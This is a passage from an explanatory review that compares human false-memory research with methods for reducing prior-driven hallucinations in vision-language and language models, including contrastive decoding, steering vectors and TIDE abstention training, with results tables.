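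For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on radiology questions, so the text made the correct answer less probable. The average was positive on the other two benchmarks. From this, the researchers hypothesize that mirages about radiology involve false visual content, while those on the other benchmarks often come from clues in the text. But even when a question gives no useful clues, a model can arrive at a common answer without anything resembling an image.

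### A detector that counts words

Research on image captions shows that a detector can easily succeed for the wrong reason. Models tend to name absent objects late in a caption, so Chen and colleagues tested a detector that used only each object's position in the caption, without any information about the image or the model's internal states. Across six models, its average AUC for identifying absent objects was 0.805, compared with 0.813 for the best of five methods based on internal signals.

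Some of those methods largely measured an object's position in the caption. Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and recalculated its score, then repeated the test by replacing those sentences with irrelevant ones. Both changes removed the earlier content, but only deletion moved the object closer to the start of the caption. In one model, position accounted for about 93% of the drop in score for one method that tracks the model's attention and about 98% for another. When errors occurred earlier in captions, methods that depended on position performed almost at chance.

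To build a detector of prior-driven reports, researchers need labels that show whether the evidence affected the answer. They could change one fact in a document, such as a date, and record whether the model gives the new date or the original. They could then train the detector on those results and test it on documents of different ages and styles. Strictly, the labels would apply only to the altered documents, because a model may use its context differently when a document agrees with what it learned in training.

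## What reduces reliance on the prior?

Detectors catch prior-driven reports only after a person or model has made them. Psychologists have also looked for ways to prevent false memories, mostly in experiments with word lists, and AI researchers have tried to make models rely more on what they are shown. Either approach can reduce false reports by improving sensitivity (d′) or only by making the person or model more cautious (a stricter criterion).

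### Warnings and repeated study

*The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* describes a typical warning, in which researchers tell participants that the words on each list are associated, that the test will include other associated words, and that they should avoid accepting these. The warning helps only a little. It lowered acceptance of lures by about five percentage points in the human data that Hou and colleagues used for comparison, and the 2026 review *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* notes that people still falsely recognise lures they have been told to avoid.

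The timing of a warning should matter. Someone warned before the list can look for the obvious missing word and note that it is absent, while a warning after the list can only change how people decide whether a word was on it. *Understanding Older Adults' Memory Distortion in the Light of Stereotype Threat* explains that researchers use late warnings to reduce bias and regard the errors that remain as genuine false memories. Many errors do remain, which counts against Miller and Wolford's view that people accept "sleep" mainly because they require less evidence for it.

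Repeating a list should strengthen memory for its exact words, but it also gives the listener more chances to think of "sleep". Aaron Benjamin (2001) found signs of both effects. After repetition, people accepted fewer lures when they had time to think and more when they had to answer quickly. *Effects of distinctive encoding on correct and false memory* (Huff, Bodner and Fawcett, 2014) lists warnings and repeated study among the methods that reduce the error, but gives average effects only for a third method, distinctive study.

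### Material that people would have remembered

In distinctive study, people do something that makes each word stand out, such as solving an anagram of it, seeing a picture of it or saying it aloud. Someone who saw pictures and is later asked about "sleep" can reason that they would remember its picture if the word had been on the list, much as a visitor to the office can reason that they would have remembered a skull. Psychologists call this the *distinctiveness heuristic*. Distinctive study might also help while people are learning the words, because those who concentrate on each word may take less notice of what the words have in common.

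Huff, Bodner and Fawcett combined nine data sets to separate these explanations. Each included a group that studied every list distinctively and a group that only read the words. For lures, d′ compares how often people accept "sleep" after studying its list with how often they accept it after studying other lists, so a low value is good. To measure caution, the researchers used

λ = z(1 − F)

where F is the false alarm rate for words connected with lists the person did not study. A higher λ means more caution. They preferred it to c, which also depends on the hit rate, because distinctive study changes hits and false alarms in opposite directions.

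| Measure | Reading only | Distinctive study | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ for listed words | 1.86 | 2.40 | 0.82 |
| λ for listed words | 1.09 | 1.44 | 0.61 |
| d′ for lures | 1.45 | 0.98 | −0.57 |
| λ for lures | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.53 |

The effect size g is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The averages correspond to accepting about 73% of lures after reading and 44% after distinctive study, while hits rise from 78% to 83%. A change in caution alone would have reduced lure acceptance to about 63%, and a change in memory for the lures alone would have reduced it to about 56%, so both contribute. Sensitivity in telling listed words from the lures for the same lists, which matters most in practice, rises from about 0.2 to 1.1. These conversions are rough because they treat averages across studies as if they came from one person.

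Pictures can affect younger and older adults differently. In a 1999 study by Schacter, Israel and Racine, younger adults who saw pictures became much more cautious about lures (λ rose from 0.58 to 1.41), but their d′ for lures stayed about the same. Older adults' caution hardly changed, but their d′ for lures fell from 1.54 to 0.89. Huff, Bodner and Fawcett calculated these figures from published group averages, so the contrast is only suggestive.

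Studying words in a distinctive way also reduces false recognition of lures other than the central one. Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020), in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, found that people who solved anagrams recognised more listed words and accepted fewer lures, whether the lures were strongly or weakly related to the list.

Trying harder at the test helps less reliably. Schacter and colleagues describe two studies that asked people to examine the details of each memory before accepting it. The instruction made no difference when related words had been presented one after another, but in one of the studies it helped when words from different lists had been mixed together. In another experiment, people were less likely to claim they had seen a picture of something they had only read about when researchers questioned them closely about the memory's source.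 People can use details to reject a lure only if they stored details that distinguish real items from lures.

### Subtracting the prior

A person cannot hear a list and also answer as if they had not heard it. A model can do the equivalent, because a tester can run it with the evidence and again without. *Contrastive decoding* makes this comparison while the model is writing. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, developed a version for documents, which works as follows:

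1. The model receives the document and the question, and gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. Higher logits mean higher probabilities.
2. The same model receives only the question and scores the tokens again. These scores reflect its prior.
3. The software moves each score further in the direction in which the document had moved it.
4. It converts the new scores into probabilities, selects a token, adds it to both versions of the text and repeats.

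The formula for the third step is

new score = (1 + α) × score with evidence − α × score without evidence

where α sets the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to

P(with) × [P(with) / P(without)]^α

One of Shi and colleagues' tests asks a model for a quotation that ends in the word "early" and begins "Better late than". The usual ending is "never". Suppose these are the only two candidates. With the instruction, the model gives "never" a probability of 0.7 and "early" 0.3. Without it, "never" gets 0.98 and "early" 0.02. If α is 1, the new weights are

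never: 0.7 × (0.7 / 0.98) = 0.5

early: 0.3 × (0.3 / 0.02) = 4.5

Dividing by their total of 5 gives "early" a probability of 0.9. The instruction had made "early" 15 times as likely, but it became the most likely option only after the correction.

With α at 1, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early open-weight model, from 25.8% to 50.6% on such proverbs. In another test, the researchers used documents in which the answer to a question had been replaced with a random name. LLaMA gave the name in the document 9.6% of the time without the method and 37.7% with it. Its score on the unaltered documents also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. The improvement reflects better use of evidence, because the right name varied between documents and a general readiness to answer would not have produced it.

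Models that already follow instructions gain much less. The larger of two FLAN-T5 models rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered documents but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered ones. Current assistants are also extensively trained to follow instructions, so they probably have less to gain than LLaMA did. Later methods try to apply the correction more selectively. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises earlier methods for favouring the context uniformly, and proposes a general formula that takes account of conflict between context and prior. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) cites other methods, including one that adapts to the conflict and one meant to avoid making answers worse.

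### Why the visual version disappointed

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) applied the idea to pictures. The method runs the model on the original picture and on a copy with heavy noise added. Because the noise hides much of the evidence, the model should rely mostly on its prior for the noisy copy. Subtracting those scores from the scores for the original should then remove the prior.

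The original results already gave some reason for doubt. On one set of POPE questions with co-occurring lures, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.1%. The published precision and recall imply that hits rose from 79% to 89% and false alarms from 29% to 37%. The method worked better on InstructBLIP, where false alarms fell from 43% to 36% and hits rose slightly.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found out why in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. When LLaVA-1.5 received a noisy picture, it usually answered "no" and did not name typical objects. Subtracting that "no" pushes the answer towards "yes". Suppose a picture contains no telephone, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 with the original picture and 0.2 with the noisy one. If α is 1, the weights are 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8 for "yes" and 0.6²/0.8 = 0.45 for "no", so the correction raises the probability of "yes" to 0.64 and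 changes the answer from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes".

On POPE, half of the objects are present, so Yin and colleagues' figures for accuracy and the share of "yes" answers are enough to calculate the rest:

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lures | Ordinary | 87.1% | 76% | 2% | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Random lures | Contrastive | 88.6% | 85% | 8% | 2.5 | 0.2 |
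| Co-occurring lures | Ordinary | 80.9% | 85% | 23% | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Co-occurring lures | Contrastive | 78.0% | 91% | 35% | 1.7 | −0.5 |

With random lures, the model had been too reluctant to say "yes", so the method improved accuracy even though sensitivity fell. With co-occurring lures, which best represent reliance on the prior, the model was already too willing to say "yes", and the method made it worse. Simply telling the model to answer "yes" if possible gave gains on POPE similar to those of contrastive decoding.

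The original paper also used a baseline that was too easy to beat. The baseline model chose words at random according to their probabilities, so when it gave "no" a probability of 91.2%, it still said "yes" 8.8% of the time. Contrastive methods usually include a filter that removes any word less than, say, a tenth as probable as the most probable one. In this example, the filter removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly even without contrast. Always choosing the most probable word, known as *greedy decoding*, has the same effect.

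Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked at 9,000 POPE questions and separated LLaVA-1.5's false "yes" answers from its correct ones. The visual contrastive method pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes", by nearly as much as it pushed the correct ones. Adding the same constant to every answer, which uses no information about the picture, raised accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9% and beat all three contrastive methods tested. The researchers chose the best constant after trying several, so its advantage may be slightly inflated.

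The result was the same for captions. With ordinary random sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions named at least one absent object. The figure was 57.2% with the visual method, 50.0% with greedy decoding, and 51.4% when the researchers replaced the contrast with random numbers of a similar size.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a less negative result in *CONCOR*, published in November. They tested four contrastive methods that weaken the evidence in different ways: VCD adds noise, ICD adds a misleading instruction, and SID and AvisC alter the visual information inside the model. The last two columns are calculated from their hits and false alarms.

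| Method | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 74.4% | 8.1% | 2.05 | 0.37 |
| VCD | 83.1% | 76.6% | 10.4% | 1.99 | 0.27 |
| ICD | 82.9% | 72.9% | 7.0% | 2.08 | 0.43 |
| SID | 84.7% | 78.3% | 8.9% | 2.13 | 0.28 |
| AvisC | 84.5% | 76.0% | 7.0% | 2.18 | 0.38 |

SID has the highest accuracy, but AvisC has the highest sensitivity and is the only method that both raises hits and lowers false alarms. Even AvisC's improvement is small. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute SID's gain to a bias towards "yes", but this seems not to explain all of it, since SID's d′ also rises a little. They then compared the scores of present and absent objects in five-option questions about 2,000 photographs. Some methods fairly consistently favoured the present object, while others made large corrections in both directions, which helps to explain why increasing α improves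 some methods and damages others. Subtracting the prior may be a sound idea, but adding noise to a picture is evidently a poor way to estimate it.

### Showing the relevant part again

A closer view might help a model that has overlooked an altered detail. *Seeing What Is Actually There*, from July 2026, tested this with PriVE-Bench, a benchmark whose altered images cover missing parts, counts, fashion logos, common objects and brain scans. The researchers gave the model a crop or an enlarged panel of the altered region without saying what had changed. They graded each answer as correct, usual (what the prior predicts) or other, which includes unclear answers and refusals to commit.

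The table shows the change, in percentage points, with whichever of the two views gave each model the better accuracy.

| Model | Correct | Usual | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +11.8 | −10.6 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | +4.5 | −4.3 | −0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +0.5 | −5.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.7 | +2.8 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.4 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.2 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
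| Gemma-3-12B | −5.2 | +6.6 | −1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −5.7 | −2.8 | +8.5 |

Only the two closed models clearly benefited from the extra view. Claude Sonnet 4 had answered 46.6% of the questions correctly without it, so its gain is substantial. The four Qwen and Gemma models gave the usual answer more often with the extra view, even though it showed them the evidence against that answer more clearly. The two InternVL models gave the usual answer less often, but mostly replaced it with unclear or uncommitted answers, and the larger one also gave fewer correct answers. Both InternVL models would therefore appear to have improved if only prior-driven errors were counted.

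The type of question mattered too. Crops raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points on average. But the model still has to count an animal's legs after they are enlarged, and both views lowered accuracy on counting questions, the better one by 3.1 points.

The researchers knew where the alteration was, which favours the method, because a model working alone would have to find it. But their prompts deliberately mentioned what is usual, which makes the prior harder to resist. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are also well over a year old, and newer models may use extra views better.

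The extra views accompanied only altered images, so the results cannot show whether a close-up also leads a model to report oddities in unaltered ones. This is plausible because cropping alone led some models to call unaltered famous photographs fake.

### Steering a model towards the image

Golovanevsky and colleagues tried to change the balance between image and prior inside the model. They compared its internal states when it answered their "this" and "most" questions about the same blue strawberry. The difference should mainly reflect whether the model was answering from the picture or from general knowledge. For each layer l, they averaged this difference over the whole dataset to get a *steering vector*:

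sₗ = average of (hₗ for "this" − hₗ for "most")

Here h is the list of numbers for the last token of the question. Adding sₗ to h while the model runs pushes the answer towards the image, and subtracting it pushes the answer towards the prior. In LLaVA-Next, layers 16 to 19 worked best for shifting colour answers towards the image.

Averaged over three models, the vectors changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual one to the pictured one. Pushing answers from the pictured one to the usual one worked for only about 53% of colours and 42% of sizes. The vectors also increased attention to the image far more than changing "most" to "this" in the question did.

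These success rates cover only questions that a model had answered wrongly without steering, so they do not measure how many correct answers the vectors would make wrong. The researchers also tested the vectors on the same dataset they used to build them. Still, the effect is more specific than a bias towards "yes", because a model can change its answer to "blue" only if it has registered that the strawberry is blue.

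In the Bayesian account, steering lowers the weight on the prior but doesn't make the evidence more precise. That should help with colours, which these models recognise well. But when shown a five-legged dog, a model that counts badly might replace "four" with another wrong number. Someone also has to decide which way to steer, because steering towards the image is a mistake when the question is about most strawberries.

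Other researchers make such changes permanent by editing the weights. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* that earlier edits made models' writing more repetitive and less coherent, because they removed useful information along with the cause of the errors. Their method changes fewer weights. They report that it reduced hallucinations by 23.4% in three older models while keeping 97.4% of general ability.

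### Training a model to decline

None of these methods specifies what a model should do when the image is missing or wrong, and neither does ordinary training. Ahmed and colleagues addressed this in October 2026 with a two-stage method called TIDE.

The first stage trains only the part of the model that passes visual information to the language model. This part receives a question with five images and learns to match the question to the right image, without seeing any answers.

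In the second stage, the model sees every training question four times, with a different image each time:

- **Correct:** the image the question is about. The target is the right answer.
- **Blank:** a black image. The target is a sentence declining to answer because the image is blank.
- **Same domain:** a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The target is a sentence declining because the image does not show what the question asks about.
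- **Other domain:** a wrong image of a different type, such as an invoice. The target is the same as for the same-domain image.

The loss is the average over the four:

L = ¼ (L_correct + L_blank + L_same + L_other)

Because the question stays the same, the model can keep the loss low only by using the image to decide whether to answer. The training set had 12,000 examples, four for each of 3,000 questions, from ten domains including radiology, documents and video.

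The researchers used this recipe on ten models in 15 training runs. They tested each model on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images, and afterwards for 3% to 18%. The table shows the average of four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random starting point.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
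| Mirages with a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages with an other-domain image | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages with a same-domain image | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Declined despite a correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

In every run of every model, most of the remaining mirages came from same-domain images. To reject another patient's X-ray, a model has to detect that it does not fit the details of the question, and sometimes nothing in the question rules it out. People found these cases hard too. Two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 answers to same-domain images, but only 13 of 140 answers to blank images.

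The last row shows the drawback, *false abstention*, which ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four Qwen runs. Accuracy on correct images stayed between 45.7% and 52.6%, close to the original 47%. A second run of InternVL3-8B did much worse. It produced mirages in only 2.9% of cases, but its false abstention rate was 44.3% and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

### Better judgement or more refusals?

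The Qwen runs with the fewest mirages also declined most often on correct images (false abstention), which suggests that the runs differed mainly in caution. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by adjusting how readily a trained model begins a sentence declining to answer. In one run, this lowered false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with mirages at 10.3%. When they adjusted two runs to the same rate of false abstention, the gap between the runs' mirage rates fell from 8.1 percentage points to at most 2.7.

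The four runs had overall mirage rates of 5.5%, 5.8%, 12.1% and 14.4%, and each type of invalid image made up a third of the total. Given the averages in the table, the two less cautious runs must have produced mirages for 32% to 40% of same-domain images on average, about the same as the 37.5% before training. The two more cautious runs produced them for no more than about 17%. So training clearly taught the model to recognise blank images, but much of its improvement on same-domain images seems to have come from declining more often.

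### Why generic refusal training failed

An easier approach would be to teach a model to decline in general. Ahmed and colleagues tried this by replacing the blank and wrong images with unanswerable questions about correct images, keeping the same sentence for declining. They also trained the model on different combinations of the four kinds of image. All of these versions used only the second stage of training.

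| Training examples | Mirages: blank | Mirages: same domain | Mirages: other domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct images, unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Correct and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and other-domain | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
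| Correct and same-domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Generic refusal training increased the model's mirages. During that training, the wording of a question was enough to determine whether to decline, so the model did not need to check the image. In the test, the questions were worded normally and only the image was wrong, and the rest of the training had taught the model to always answer normal questions. Training on an existing dataset that teaches models to reject false statements about a correct image failed in the same way, and the model produced mirages for 73.9% of invalid images.

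The same reasoning explains why the model trained on correct and blank images learned to decline when the image was black but kept answering questions about wrong images. Training on wrong images from the question's own domain carried over well to wrong images from other domains. The reverse transfer was weaker, presumably because a model can tell an X-ray from an invoice without looking closely at either. But mirages were about as rare when the researchers picked wrong images at random from the whole training set as when they used the structured selection.

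The second stage may account for nearly all of the improvement. Alone, it reduced mirages in this test to 6.1%, with false abstention of 22.2%. The first stage alone increased Qwen's mirages from 45.0% to 72.6%, and running it after the second stage largely undid the training on wrong images. The researchers did not test the second stage alone on the other nine models, so the benefit of combining the two is unclear.

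### Comparing the methods at equal caution

A model that always declines never produces a mirage. The fairest comparison therefore asks which method leaves the fewest false reports for a given number of lost correct ones. Ahmed and colleagues compared TIDE with three ways of making the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B decline:

| Method | Mirages | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% |
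| Instruction to decline if unsure of the image | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Asking the model to check the image first | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Separate program that rejects mismatched images | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% |

Asking the model to check the image almost eliminated mirages, but it also made the model reject 71% of the correct images. The separate program did about as well as TIDE at deciding when to decline, although the trained model correctly answered more of the questions about correct images (45.4% against 38.4%). TIDE's advantage was clearer in models other than Qwen, which had the fewest mirages to begin with. When the two methods had equal rates of false abstention, TIDE produced reliably fewer mirages than the program in 9 of 13 comparisons across models, and reliably more in one.

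The other methods can be judged by the same standard, though the evidence for some of them is incomplete.

| Method | Does discrimination improve? | Does caution change? |
|---|---|---|
| Late warning (people) | Little sign of it | Yes, people become more cautious |
| Distinctive study (people) | Yes | Yes, people also become more cautious |
| Contrastive decoding with documents | Yes, in older models | Not measured |
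| Contrastive decoding with noisy images | No | Yes, but models become less cautious |
| Extra views: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Probably, but untested on unaltered images | Little change |
| Extra views: InternVL models | Little or none | Yes, more answers are unclear or uncommitted |
| Steering towards the image | Unknown, because the tests left out correct answers | Not measured |
| Generic refusal training | No | Models become less cautious about invalid images |
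| TIDE | Yes for blank images, little for same-domain ones | Yes, by an amount that varies between runs |

During learning, distinctive study and TIDE both add information that separates real cases from false ones, whereas a late warning or an instruction to decline can only change how a person or model uses existing information.

Models also learn a fairly narrow skill from TIDE. Learning to decline when given the wrong X-ray does not teach a model to count the fifth leg on a dog in an altered image. The training carried over to domains the model had not seen, where the mirage rate averaged 9.0%, and to the separate MMStar benchmark, where it fell from 38.0% to 5.2% without any loss of accuracy. But on HallusionBench, where many questions concern altered images, accuracy barely changed, from 56.2% to 56.7%.
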